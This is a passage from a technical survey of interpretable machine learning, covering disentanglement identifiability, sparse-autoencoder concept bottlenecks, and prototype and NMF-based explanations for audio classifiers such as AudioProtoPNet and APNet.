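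An example with two factors shows the idea. A program draws grey discs, using z₁ for the size and z₂ for the brightness. Both are independent standard normal variables, which follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) · exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

Now rotate the two numbers by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

Squaring and adding gives u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², because the terms containing z₁z₂ cancel. A rotation also leaves areas unchanged, so the density of (u₁, u₂) is (1/2π) · exp(−(u₁² + u₂²)/2). This is the same formula as for (z₁, z₂), so u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard normal variables.

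A second program could take u₁ and u₂ as its inputs, rotate them back and draw the same disc. The two programs produce the same pictures equally often, so no one can tell from any collection of pictures which program drew them. But the programs use different factors. If the size z₁ goes from 1 to 2 while the brightness z₂ stays at 0, the second program's inputs both go from 0.71 to 1.41.

The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors that have a density. There are infinitely many ways to mix them so that every new variable depends on every old one and the distribution stays the same. If the factors aren't normal, one can transform each into a normal variable, rotate, and then reverse the transformations.

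Self-explaining networks have this problem too. Rotating the concept scores and their weights together changes neither the weighted sum nor the stability penalty, and the decoder can undo the rotation before it reconstructs the image. Only the sparsity penalty, which encourages few active concepts, can favour one set of concepts over its rotated versions.

### Luck in training

A method could still work in practice if its built-in assumptions happened to suit the data. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models with six methods. Each method compresses an image into ten numbers, with a penalty that encourages those numbers to be independent. The study combined the six methods with six penalty strengths, seven sets of simple images with known factors, and 50 random seeds, which determine a network's starting values.

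The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the true factors. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Runs with poor settings and a lucky seed often beat runs with good settings and an unlucky one. Measures that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the lucky runs. When the settings that had done best on one dataset and score were used on a different dataset and score, they matched or beat randomly chosen settings only 54.9% of the time. The longer version of the paper, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the scores don't always agree on which models have separated the factors.

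The theorem only covers learners that see unlabelled single images and assume nothing about how the factors produce them. Extra information can help a learner choose between z and u. Two discs that differ only in size have one different z value but two different u values, so such pairs favour z. Labels for some of the images would also help, and Locatello and colleagues suggest using the order of frames in a video or letting the learner interact with its surroundings.

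Assumptions about the data can help too. Suppose most factors are zero in most images. Rotating the point (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has two nonzero numbers instead of one, and the sum of their absolute values rises from 1 to 1.41. A learner trained to keep this sum small would keep the original description.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders use this preference. An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it, while a sparse one usually has more hidden units than inputs but activates only a few at a time. The reason for this design, according to *Position* (2025), is that a dataset may contain many concepts, but a single image or sentence often contains very few.

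In the version that Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, use for images, the input is the list of features a that a backbone computes. The encoder turns it into scores s, and the decoder turns the scores back into an approximation â:

s = ReLU(W_E a)

â = W_D s

Training minimises

‖â − a‖² + λ · (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises large scores, and λ sets its weight. Each column of W_D is a direction in the latent space. Together the columns form an overcomplete dictionary, meaning one with more entries than the latent space has dimensions.

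Suppose the backbone has two features and the dictionary contains (1, 0) for "dog", (0, 1) for "grass" and (0.6, 0.8) for "dog on grass". An image with the features (1.2, 1.6) can be written as 1.2 times the first entry plus 1.6 times the second, for a total score of 2.8, or as twice the third entry, for a total of 2. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the third entry. If dogs and grass often appear together, this penalty can lead the autoencoder to represent them as one concept, even though a person would name two.

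### A bottleneck named after training

Rao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 units on the 1,024 image features of CLIP, a network that matches images with phrases. The training images came from CC3M, a large collection of captioned web pictures, but the autoencoder used neither captions nor class labels.

To name a unit, the software takes its dictionary entry, which is what the decoder would output if only that unit were active. This entry lies in the same space as CLIP's word embeddings, so the software can compare it with those of the 20,000 most frequent English words and choose the word with the highest cosine similarity. The resulting names include "turquoise", "sunglasses", "fog" and "asleep". The units then become the bottleneck, and a linear predictor learns to predict labels from their scores. Only this last step uses labels, so the same units can be used for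 several datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent with a CLIP ResNet-50. Places365 is a dataset of scenes.

| Model | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on CLIP's features | 73.3 | 53.4 | 88.7 | 70.3 |
| Discover-then-name | 72.9 | 53.5 | 87.6 | 67.5 |
| LaBo | 68.9 | – | 87.9 | 69.1 |
| Label-free | 67.5 | 49.0 | 86.4 | 65.1 |

With a CLIP transformer, the model reached 79.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80.2% for the linear classifier. Discovering concepts therefore lowers accuracy only slightly, but the bottleneck has eight units for every feature, so it can pass on CLIP's information even if its units don't represent meaningful concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders with an encoder or decoder frozen at random values were only 3% to 8% worse than fully trained ones at predicting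 labels from five units.

Accuracy drops sharply when the explanations have to be short. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, measure an explanation's length by the number of concepts needed to cover 95% of the contributions to a class score. When they limited Rao and colleagues' model to an average of five concepts, its ImageNet accuracy was 46.7% with the ResNet-50 and 60.2% with the transformer.

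To test whether the units make sense to people, Rao and colleagues showed 22 participants the top images for 15 of the autoencoder's units and nine of CLIP's own. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether the images had something in common and whether the unit's name described it. The autoencoder's units scored significantly higher for consistency than CLIP's, and their names were generally rated more accurate. But the units drawn from the 2,000 that matched their assigned words worst, about a quarter of the dictionary, scored poorly. The ratings therefore support the method only for well-matched units.

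Some units get bad names because the vocabulary lacks better ones. The software named two units "bridge", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When Rao and colleagues added those two phrases to the vocabulary, the software chose them. When they removed "bridge" instead, it named the units "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with well-known bridges of these kinds.

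Even rough names can be useful. In the Waterbirds-100 dataset, land birds always appear on land and waterbirds on water in the training set, but not in the test set. Rao and colleagues trained a model with five concepts for each of the two classes. The concepts for "waterbird" were "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing". Deleting the concepts that weren't birds raised overall accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4%, and accuracy for waterbirds on land from 57.5% to 71.3%. Deleting the bird concepts instead lowered overall accuracy to 60.8%. The names were accurate enough to separate evidence about the bird from evidence about the background, but too imprecise to describe the bird's parts. Rao and colleagues found no concepts as detailed as those in CUB.

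### Different concepts from the same data

If an autoencoder finds the concepts that a network uses, a second training run should find them again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 units on the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed between runs. The runs shared just 30% of their features.

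In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in vision networks. They paired the dictionary entries of two runs so that the average cosine between paired entries was as high as possible. For one common type of autoencoder on the vision network DINOv2, that average was about 0.5. They interpret this as roughly half of the concepts surviving and half being new, though the average would also be 0.5 if every entry had turned by 60 degrees. In one case, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no good counterpart in another run.

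To make dictionaries more stable, Fel and colleagues required each entry to be a weighted average of features from real images, similar to ProtoQuant's codes. The resulting dictionaries were about as stable as those of older methods, and with a slightly looser constraint they reconstructed the features as well as ordinary sparse autoencoders do.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (*Beyond SAEs*, 2026) blame the encoder, which has to estimate all the scores in a single step. Their method, ConSDL, instead searches for the best scores for each input separately, which makes training slower. They tested it on artificial data built from a known dictionary. A standard autoencoder recovered the dictionary almost perfectly when it had 3,072 equally common entries, with an average cosine of 0.98, but the average was only 0.37 with 12,288 entries. ConSDL recovered the dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 settings,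 including those where some concepts were much rarer than others.

The true dictionary is unknown for real networks, so Choi and colleagues could only compare results across runs. ConSDL's dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.84 between runs, only 1.9% higher than those of the most consistent earlier method, but its scores for individual inputs were 13.3% more consistent than the best earlier ones. On CLIP, about 9,000 of the 12,288 entries in ConSDL's dictionary had a close match in other runs, compared with about 4,000 for a standard autoencoder.

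The concepts in a stable dictionary can still depend on the researchers' choices, such as the dictionary's size. In a small ConSDL dictionary, one entry stood for golden retrievers. A dictionary four times as large had six corresponding entries, for features such as fur, tails and puppies. Both divisions make sense, but the data don't determine which one an explanation should use.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives a partly reassuring explanation of why runs differ. The stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while each unstable feature contributes little. Groups of unstable features often cover the same few dimensions in every run, but each run divides those dimensions differently, which is a small-scale version of the rotated-disc problem.

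Users may not need many runs to find the unstable features. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that statistics from a single run rank a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time. Stability also depends on the number of active units per input. After the longest training in that paper, about 64% of features were stable with 64 active units, but almost none were with 256.

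### One meaning or several

A unit can appear in every training run and still respond to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced a score for how consistently each unit represents a single meaning, and a large human study supported the score. Sparsity and larger dictionaries improved it. Matryoshka autoencoders gave the best results. Their dictionaries are nested, so the first entries alone must give a rough reconstruction.

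Other measures give different results. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared five bottlenecks with discovered concepts, including Rao and colleagues' model. One measure is how much a vision-language model's descriptions vary across the image regions behind a concept's 15 highest scores. By this measure, the concepts of all five models were highly mixed, and the two models with Matryoshka autoencoders were among the worst. Alshami and colleagues' own measure uses no descriptions and is based on whether the regions form separate visual clusters, and the same two models scored best on it.

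They prefer their own measure because it agrees with earlier user studies and matched people's judgements slightly better in a new one. But 15 regions with nothing in common wouldn't form clear clusters either, so a meaningless unit could pass. A separate test of how similar a concept's regions are to one another gave low scores for all five models, especially on datasets where the concepts are small parts of the image. The Matryoshka models did better on average, but it is too early to say that most discovered concepts have a single meaning.

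### Treating the name as a guess

Some autoencoders have more than 100,000 units, too many for people to name by hand. Researchers usually show a language model the inputs that activate a unit and ask it what those inputs have in common, as *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) explains. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) names the concepts of a CLIP bottleneck in a similar way.

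De Santis and colleagues argue that a name given to an autoencoder unit is "only a hypothesis" about what the unit does, so they don't use these units as the bottleneck. Their method works with any trained image network. They give GPT-4.1, a multimodal language model, ten images that activate a unit and ten that don't, and it generates a name. GPT-4.1 then labels about 1,000 images for whether the named concept is present, and a new concept predictor learns from these labels. Even if the name misdescribes the original unit, the new predictor learns from images labelled for the named concept. At the paper's prices, naming and labelling the 2,648 ImageNet concepts cost about $420.

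The table shows accuracy in per cent when an average of five concepts covers 95% of the contributions to a class score.

| Model | CUB | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.67 | 79.37 | 76.15 |
| De Santis and colleagues | 73.70 | 72.75 | 72.18 |
| Label-free | 58.08 | 61.44 | 62.20 |
| Discover-then-name, transformer | 48.12 | 43.92 | 60.23 |

Discover-then-name is at a disadvantage on birds and skin lesions because it works only with CLIP, while the other models start from networks already trained for the task. Its lead over the label-free model is more informative and suggests that concepts taken from a network are more useful to that network than concepts from a list written in advance.

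When De Santis and colleagues replaced the concept names with random words on CUB, their model became less accurate when explanations used three to five concepts. With ten or more, the random words did about as well as the real names. The same test supports the suspicion that VLG-CBM's labels reveal the species, because VLG-CBM with its original labelling method came close to the ordinary network's accuracy using random words and only one or two concepts per decision.

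Some of the names GPT-4.1 gave to concepts are also doubtful. Several names for mole concepts referred to skin tone, probably because the highlighted regions it saw included the skin around the mole. On CUB, the new concept predictor ranked images that had a concept above those that didn't 90% of the time, but GPT-4.1 had also supplied the labels for this test. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no systematic way to check whether concept scores are grounded.

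## AudioProtoPNet: bird calls compared with stored pieces of spectrogram

Prototype networks also work on audio, because engineers can turn a recording into a picture and give it to a network designed for photographs. *AudioProtoPNet* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2024) adapted ProtoPNet in this way to recognise 9,734 bird species by their songs and calls.

### From waveform to picture

The picture is a spectrogram. To compute one, software cuts the recording into short overlapping frames and uses a Fourier transform to measure the strength of each frequency in each frame. It keeps these magnitudes and discards the phases, which describe where each tone is in its cycle, then places the frames side by side, with time running left to right and frequency bottom to top.

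AudioProtoPNet uses five-second clips with 32,000 samples a second. Each frame covers 2,048 samples (64 milliseconds), and a new one starts every 256 samples. The transform measures 1,025 frequencies from 0 to 16,000 Hz, which the software merges into 256 bands. The bands follow the mel scale, which imitates human hearing by using narrow bands for low frequencies and wide ones for high frequencies. The software then takes logarithms so that faint sounds remain visible. The result has 256 rows and about 625 columns, or roughly 160,000 numbers. That is as many as the clip has samples, but neighbouring numbers now describe nearby frequencies and times.

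*Music Classification* (2021) gives two reasons why spectrograms suit image networks: nearby points are related, and the networks can recognise a pattern after it has shifted. A call that comes one second later produces the same pattern 125 columns further right. Heinrich and colleagues even started from a backbone already trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

### Pitch, overlap and missing phases

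Moving a pattern to the right in a spectrogram only changes when the sound occurs, but moving it up changes the sound itself. *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (2026) contrasts this with a photograph, where similar textures in two corners may both be grass. Similar textures below 50 Hz and above 16,000 Hz in a spectrogram are probably unrelated.

A flute playing a note at 500 Hz also produces tones at 1,000 and 1,500 Hz, called harmonics. If a spectrogram's rows are evenly spaced in frequency, moving this pattern up by 200 Hz gives 700, 1,200 and 1,700 Hz. These are no longer multiples of the lowest tone, so the result isn't the same sound at a higher pitch. *Audio Spectrogram Representations for Processing with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) concludes that image networks can't treat such spectrograms like photographs. The mel scale reduces the problem without removing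 it. The problem may matter little in practice, since *Music Classification* reports that networks designed around harmonics did no better than ordinary ones.

Harmonics matter more for explanations because they spread one sound over distant rows, so a small rectangle may contain only a fraction of it. *The Good, The Efficient and the Inductive Biases* (2024) adds that sounds are transparent. Two birds singing at once both contribute to the same points of the spectrogram, whereas a branch in front of a bird hides it in a photo. One can't simply subtract one bird from the other, because two tones of magnitude 1 can add up to 2 or to 0 depending on their phases, which the spectrogram doesn't include.

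### APNet: prototypes a person can hear

AudioProtoPNet's main predecessor in audio is APNet, which Zinemanas, Rocamora and colleagues (2021) introduced in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for Automatic Sound Classification*. Each APNet prototype represents a whole clip instead of a part. The prototypes lie in the latent space of an autoencoder, so the decoder can turn them into spectrograms.

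*Applying Visual Domain Style Transfer and Texture Synthesis Techniques to Audio* (2019) explains that software must estimate the missing phases before it can turn such a spectrogram into sound. APNet uses the Griffin-Lim algorithm, which starts with arbitrary phases, computes a waveform from them, and then computes that waveform's spectrogram. The new magnitudes differ from the intended ones because the frames overlap and their initial phases don't fit together. The algorithm restores the intended magnitudes, keeps the new phases, and repeats these steps until the computed magnitudes nearly match the intended ones.

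The resulting sound depends on a training clip as well as the prototype. The decoder needs the position of the strongest point in each small block of the spectrogram, which normally comes from the encoder. A prototype never passed through the encoder, so Zinemanas and colleagues use the positions from the most similar training clip. They judge from listening that the prototypes represent their classes. *Medley-Solos-DB results*, a web page for a later music model called PECMAE, lets visitors compare APNet's prototypes with real recordings of instruments.

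APNet also takes the meaning of the vertical axis into account. It compares a clip with prototype j one frequency row at a time and then adds up the rows:

s_j = Σ_f H_j[f] · exp(−‖Z[f] − P_j[f]‖²)

Here Z[f] and P_j[f] are the features of the clip and the prototype in row f, and H_j[f] is a learned weight. Suppose a clip has only two rows, and a siren in it is hard to hear behind a shouting woman. The squared distance to a siren prototype is 2 in the row that her voice dominates and 0.1 in the other, so the similarities are 0.14 and 0.90. With equal weights of 0.5, the total is 0.52, but with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 it is 0.83. Zinemanas and colleagues show a real clip like this, where the two closest prototypes belonged to "children playing" with equal weights and to "siren" with the learned weights.

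But the formula compares the features at each moment with the prototype's features at the same moment, so a bark that comes a second later no longer lines up with a "dog bark" prototype. ProtoPNet's max pooling avoids this by taking the best match at any position, but on a spectrogram it ignores differences in pitch as well as time. A backbone can partly make up for this, since a large receptive field can show how far a pattern is from the spectrogram's edge.

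Zinemanas and colleagues tested APNet on recognizing ten kinds of city noise (more than 8,000 clips), eight musical instruments, and 35 spoken words (more than 100,000 clips). They describe its accuracy as comparable to that of three opaque networks. APNet identified the instrument correctly 65.8% of the time. Removing near-duplicate prototypes and training a little longer raised this to 68.2%. After they also removed redundant features, APNet beat the best opaque network by 1.8 points, though the extra training may explain part of the gain.

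### Several birds in one recording

Whole-clip prototypes work poorly for rainforest recordings, where many species call at once. If a prototype represents five seconds of forest, a person can't tell which of the sounds in it matters. AudioProtoPNet therefore matches parts of clips, as ProtoPNet did with images.

Heinrich and colleagues first trained an ordinary network, ConvNeXt, on about 1.5 million clips from Xeno-Canto, a public collection of bird recordings. Then they froze its backbone and replaced the last layer with prototypes. Their preferred version has five prototypes per species, or 48,670 in total. The model matches them to a clip as ProtoPNet does, but uses cosine similarity.

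The rest of the calculation changes so that the model can identify several species at once. Each prototype affects only its own species, and its weight can't be negative. A species' score is the weighted sum of its similarities plus a baseline, which starts at −2. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a confidence. Suppose the baseline is still −2 and only one prototype per species matters, with a weight of 5. If a robin prototype has a similarity of 0.8 to a clip, the score is 2 and the confidence is 88%. In the same clip, a grosbeak prototype with a similarity of 0.7 gives 82%, and a wren prototype with 0.1 gives 18%. In ProtoPNet, the softmax would make the confidences for all species add up to 100%, so the robin and the grosbeak couldn't both be above 50%.

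Each prototype in AudioProtoPNet is a learned point in the latent space, not a stored piece of a real recording, because the model leaves out ProtoPNet's projection step. The software illustrates each prototype with the five most similar training clips and draws a rectangle around the best match in each. Heinrich and colleagues mention that Griffin-Lim could make prototypes audible, but they show theirs as pictures. Playing the matching stretch of the original recording would be simpler and would keep the real phases, though a listener would also hear everything outside the rectangle's frequency range.

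### Accuracy on field recordings

Xeno-Canto contributors usually point a microphone at one bird. The seven test sets come from unattended recorders in places such as the Amazon, Hawaii and the Sierra Nevada, and have more noise and more overlapping bird sounds. The table gives averages over these sets. Perch is Google's bird-sound network, which Heinrich and colleagues considered the best available.

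| Model | cmAP | AUROC | Top guess correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioProtoPNet, five prototypes per species | 0.42 | 0.90 | 62% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.38 | 0.84 | 56% |
| Perch | 0.36 | 0.84 | 61% |

AUROC is the probability that a clip containing a species ranks above one that doesn't. The stricter cmAP is higher when fewer wrong clips appear among the top-ranked ones for each species, and it is averaged over species. AudioProtoPNet's lead was largest in the Amazon, with a cmAP of 0.30 compared with 0.21 for ConvNeXt and 0.18 for Perch. Perch's top guess was right more often than AudioProtoPNet's in Hawaii and on coffee farms in Colombia and Costa Rica. One prototype per species gave a cmAP of 0.40, and using ten or twenty prototypes instead of five brought no further gain.

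One possible reason the readable last layer beats the opaque one on the same features is that ConvNeXt averages its features over the whole spectrogram before classifying. This can drown out a short call, while AudioProtoPNet looks for the best match anywhere in the spectrogram. That difference has little to do with readability. The advantage also disappeared when the team compared the two designs again in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2025). They trained separate models for each region, using only the species in that region's test set, and both designs averaged 0.38. The safer conclusion is that the prototypes don't reduce accuracy on this task.

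Later researchers have adopted prototypes mainly because they work well, and the gains they report don't depend on whether a person can understand the prototypes. Rauch et al. (2025), in *Can Masked Autoencoders Also Listen to Birds?*, used prototypes to identify species from the features of a frozen network and gained up to 37 points over a linear classifier. *Unmute the Patch Tokens* (2025) no longer ties prototypes to classes and limits each number in them to two possible values, which cuts memory use by a factor of 32. *Perch 2.0* (van Merriënboer, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's newer bird model, which uses a prototype classifier to help with training. The model achieved the best results yet on the benchmark that contains Heinrich and colleagues' test sets.

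### What the prototypes contain

Heinrich and colleagues examined the prototypes of two species closely, the mountain chickadee and the yellow-rumped warbler, which they considered typical. They compared the matching clips with descriptions in a field guide and did not ask ornithologists to judge them.

Many of the prototypes made sense. One chickadee prototype matched the whistled song, another the gurgling song, and two matched the first and second halves of the "chick-a-dee" call. But the remaining chickadee prototype matched three different vocalisations. Two of the warbler's prototypes matched its song, even though training pushes the prototypes of a species to point in different directions. Several calls had no prototype, including the alarm calls of both species, so the model may not recognise them. A user can see this gap by looking through the prototypes, which would be much harder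 with an opaque network.

Another warbler prototype mostly matched background noise. Since no weight can be negative, noise that resembles this prototype can only raise the warbler's score. Training provides some protection against this by adding birdless background noise to half of the clips, often mixing up to three clips and combining their labels, and sometimes replacing a clip with one that has no bird. The noise prototype remained despite these measures, and users have no way to remove it from the model. APNet has a web application where users can listen to prototypes, delete them and retrain the model.

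A second species in a recording can also mislead the reader. The clip that best matches a prototype of the black-headed grosbeak is labelled "warbling vireo", although a grosbeak is calling in the background. The rectangle helps by marking the grosbeak's call. One of the warbler's prototypes matched a recording of a brown creeper, which has no similar call, and Heinrich and colleagues suspect a faulty label. In a test clip with a robin and a grosbeak, the heat maps separated the two birds correctly. But the robin's song surrounded the grosbeak's call, so the example is easier than two birds singing at the same pitch and time.

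### Disturbing the similarities

Hoffmann and colleagues showed that adding invisible noise to an image could make a "head" prototype match a stomach. In their 2025 paper, Heinrich and colleagues tried something similar with sound, searching for small changes to a spectrogram that would make its features resemble a randomly chosen prototype. The first column of the table gives the largest change allowed at any point, in standard deviations of the spectrogram's values. "Performance kept" scores how much of its cmAP the model keeps, and "resistance" measures how little the features moved towards the chosen prototype. Both are at most 1.

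| Largest change | Performance kept | Resistance | Performance kept after adversarial training | Resistance after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Heinrich and colleagues point out that resistance stays fairly high even with ordinary training, so it is hard to imitate an arbitrary prototype. But a species' score depends only on the similarities to its own prototypes, so performance can't collapse unless those similarities change. The explanations must therefore have changed too, though not always towards the prototype the attack targeted. Prototypes also gave little protection against attacks on the answer itself. A change of 0.01 left AudioProtoPNet with 3% of its performance and ConvNeXt with 2%.

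Adversarial training raised AudioProtoPNet's average cmAP on unaltered recordings from 0.38 to 0.42, although it had greatly reduced accuracy for Hoffmann and colleagues. The test recordings differ so much from the training recordings that learning to ignore small changes helps even when the recordings are unaltered. The method makes training slower. The team left natural disturbances such as echoes and different microphones to future work. These would be the closest counterpart in sound to the JPEG traces that had misled ProtoPNet. The team also left studies of whether the more stable explanations help people to future work.

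Another approach shapes the latent space so that its distances match people's sense of similarity. *Fiber Bundle Networks* (2025) does this for whole classes, with a penalty that keeps the prototypes for related sounds such as "ocean waves" and "rain" close together. The penalty doesn't control which features of a recording make it resemble a prototype.

### Prototypes of artificial voices

In September 2026, Negroni, Bestagini and Tubaro applied ProtoPNet to the forensic task of working out which program produced a piece of artificial speech (*Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks*). They trained it on English clips from 44 families of speech synthesisers. With six prototypes per family, it was right 99.65% of the time, compared with 99.06% for an ordinary network with the same backbone. Unlike AudioProtoPNet, their model keeps the projection step.

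For 38 of the 44 families, the prototype that mattered most was centred above 3,000 Hz. This fits earlier findings that synthesisers leave most of their traces at high frequencies. But the backbone's final grid has only three frequency rows and 13 time columns for four seconds of speech, so the explanation can only place a trace in the low, middle or high frequencies. Most families relied mainly on one of their six prototypes.

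The model's average accuracy fell to 60.5% across 38 other languages. Negroni and colleagues traced much of the drop to four families whose training clips came from systems built on recordings of a single speaker. Without these families, accuracy was 89.1% across the remaining 34 languages. These families' prototypes may have partly matched the speaker's voice instead of traces of the synthesiser, which would be a failure of grounding.

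Such a mistake is hard to notice in the explanation because the voice and the synthesiser's traces appear in the same coarse region of the spectrogram. Someone looking at a bird photograph can check whether the rectangle contains a beak. Sounds have fewer parts with familiar names, and *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) points out that a concept in audio may be a rhythm or a timbre instead of an identifiable source. In synthetic speech, the relevant evidence may be inaudible to most listeners.

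## Sounds split into parts a listener can play

Overlapping sounds add up instead of hiding one another. The air pressures from two sources add exactly. Their magnitudes in a spectrogram also add roughly, because most sounds have little energy at many frequencies at any moment. Researchers can therefore write the spectrogram of a busy street as a sum of simpler spectrograms, convert each one back into sound and listen to it.

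### Writing a spectrogram as a sum

The classic method is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). It starts from a spectrogram V, a table with one row per frequency and one column per moment, and searches for two smaller tables whose product comes close to it:

V ≈ WH

Each column of W is the spectrum of one component, meaning the strength of every frequency in it. The matching row of H is that component's loudness over time. The user chooses the number of components. No number in W or H may be negative, so one component can never cancel another.

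Suppose a recording contains a hum and a click. From low to high frequency, the hum's spectrum is (2, 1, 0), and its loudness at four moments is (1, 1, 2, 0). The click's spectrum is (0, 1, 3), and its loudness is (0, 1, 0, 1). Together they give this spectrogram:

| Frequency | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Middle | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Low | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

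NMF receives only these twelve numbers. In this example, it can recover the hum and the click exactly, except for their volume, because doubling a spectrum and halving its loudness gives the same twelve numbers. The hum has no high frequencies and the click has no low ones, so any other pair of spectra would need a negative number somewhere.

Real sounds are harder to separate. If the hum also had some energy at the high frequency, one could subtract a little of the click's spectrum from the hum's and turn the click up whenever the hum sounds, without changing the table. Locatello and colleagues proved that identifying the factors behind unlabelled data requires further assumptions. The ban on negative numbers is one such assumption, and it reduces the number of possible splits but doesn't always leave only one.

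To play the hum, software takes the hum's share of each point in the original spectrogram. At moment 2, that is all of the low frequency, half of the middle one and none of the high one. The software then attaches the phases of the original recording and converts the result into sound. *Audible Networks* (Burred and Cella, 2025) notes that parts made from such shares add up exactly to the recording. APNet had to estimate its phases, but here they come from the recording. Where two sounds overlap, they are the phases of the mixture.

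### Playing the evidence for a class

*Tackling Interpretability in Audio Classification Networks with Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2023) connects these components to a neural network that classifies sounds. The method first learns a dictionary W from training clips and freezes it. A second network, the interpreter, takes the last three blocks of the classifier's hidden layers as input and outputs H, the loudness of each component over time. The interpreter then condenses each row of H into one number and computes the score for each class as a weighted sum of these numbers.

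Training combines three penalties:

disagreement with the classifier + α · ‖X − WH‖² + β · (sum of all entries of H)

X is the spectrogram on a logarithmic scale. The middle term makes H behave like real loudness, and the last keeps the number of active components low. Suppose three components contribute 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 to the score for "dog". With a threshold of a tenth of the largest contribution, the software plays only the first two.

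The method has two versions. The team introduced the post-hoc version in *Listen to Interpret* (2022). It explains a trained classifier without changing it. On ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 five-second clips of 50 everyday sounds, the classifier was right 82.5% of the time, slightly more often than people (81.3%). But the interpreter's top prediction matched the classifier's for only 65.7% of clips. For about one clip in three, the components led to a different answer from the one they were meant to explain. This mismatch is an example of Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations.

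Parekh and colleagues also deleted the relevant components from the recordings and ran the classifier again. With the threshold at 0.1, its probability for the original answer fell by a median of 0.113. Deleting the same number of less relevant components lowered it by less than 0.0001. The method therefore finds components that affect the classifier, but the classifier usually keeps most of its confidence without them.

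Agreement with the classifier also trades off against accuracy about the sound. On SONYC-UST, a dataset of recordings from noise sensors in New York, raising α from 10 to 100 lowered one measure of agreement from 0.900 to 0.612.

Fifteen people took part in a listening test of the post-hoc version. Each heard ten city recordings with two explanations, one from this method and one from SLIME, which cuts a recording into blocks of time or frequency and tests how switching them off changes the classifier's answer. They rated how well each explanation matched the part of the recording that belonged to the class the classifier had named. They preferred the new method for music, dogs and alarms, and SLIME for machinery impacts, with no clear winner for the other classes. The named class was audible in every recording, so the test measured how cleanly the method extracts the sound of a class. It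 couldn't show whether listeners would notice a classifier that had relied on something else.

In the by-design version, the interpreter's output is the prediction, and training adjusts the classifier's layers together with the interpreter. The third dataset, OpenMIC-2018, has 20,000 music clips labelled with 20 instruments.

| Dataset and measure | By-design version | APNet | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
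| ESC-50, accuracy | 70.1% | 63.6% | 82.5% |
| SONYC-UST, area under precision-recall curve | 0.581 | 0.422 | 0.601 |
| OpenMIC-2018, F1 | 0.825 | 0.563 | 0.831 |

The loss is small on two datasets and large on the third. Parekh and colleagues consider the deletion test much less important for this version, since the components produce the answer. But the components' loudness still comes from opaque layers. When they computed it from the spectrogram by NMF alone, a linear classifier reached only 39.4% on ESC-50, or 46.7% if training also adjusted the dictionary. Much of the remaining gain probably comes from the deep network, which may be better at telling which component is sounding. Because H has to match the recording only approximately, the network could also be adding information about the class that no listener can hear, much as a "curved beak" score can encode the species.

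### Scoring the sound itself

Shoda, Louhi Kasahara and colleagues (2026), in *AnomSep*, point out a related weakness: the classifier may give a different answer if the played explanation is fed back to it. Their own system avoids this for a simpler task, flagging unusual sounds in security recordings. It learns a dictionary only from normal sounds at the site and writes each new spectrogram as WH + R, where R is whatever the dictionary can't reproduce. If the dictionary contains only the hum from the earlier example, the column (2, 2, 3) leaves (0, 1, 3), which is the click. The system converts R into sound and bases the anomaly score on that sound's energy, so a guard can play exactly what the system measured.

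Plain NMF does badly here when people talk. The spectrum of a voice changes constantly, so a small dictionary misses some of it, and the leftover speech sets off false alarms. Shoda and colleagues therefore pass both parts through a large neural network that cleans up the separation, and report that the result is competitive with a detector that outputs only a score. Nobody can follow why the network removes particular sounds, but a guard can compare its output with the original recording, which is much easier than judging a hidden feature.

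### Prototypes that adapt to a recording

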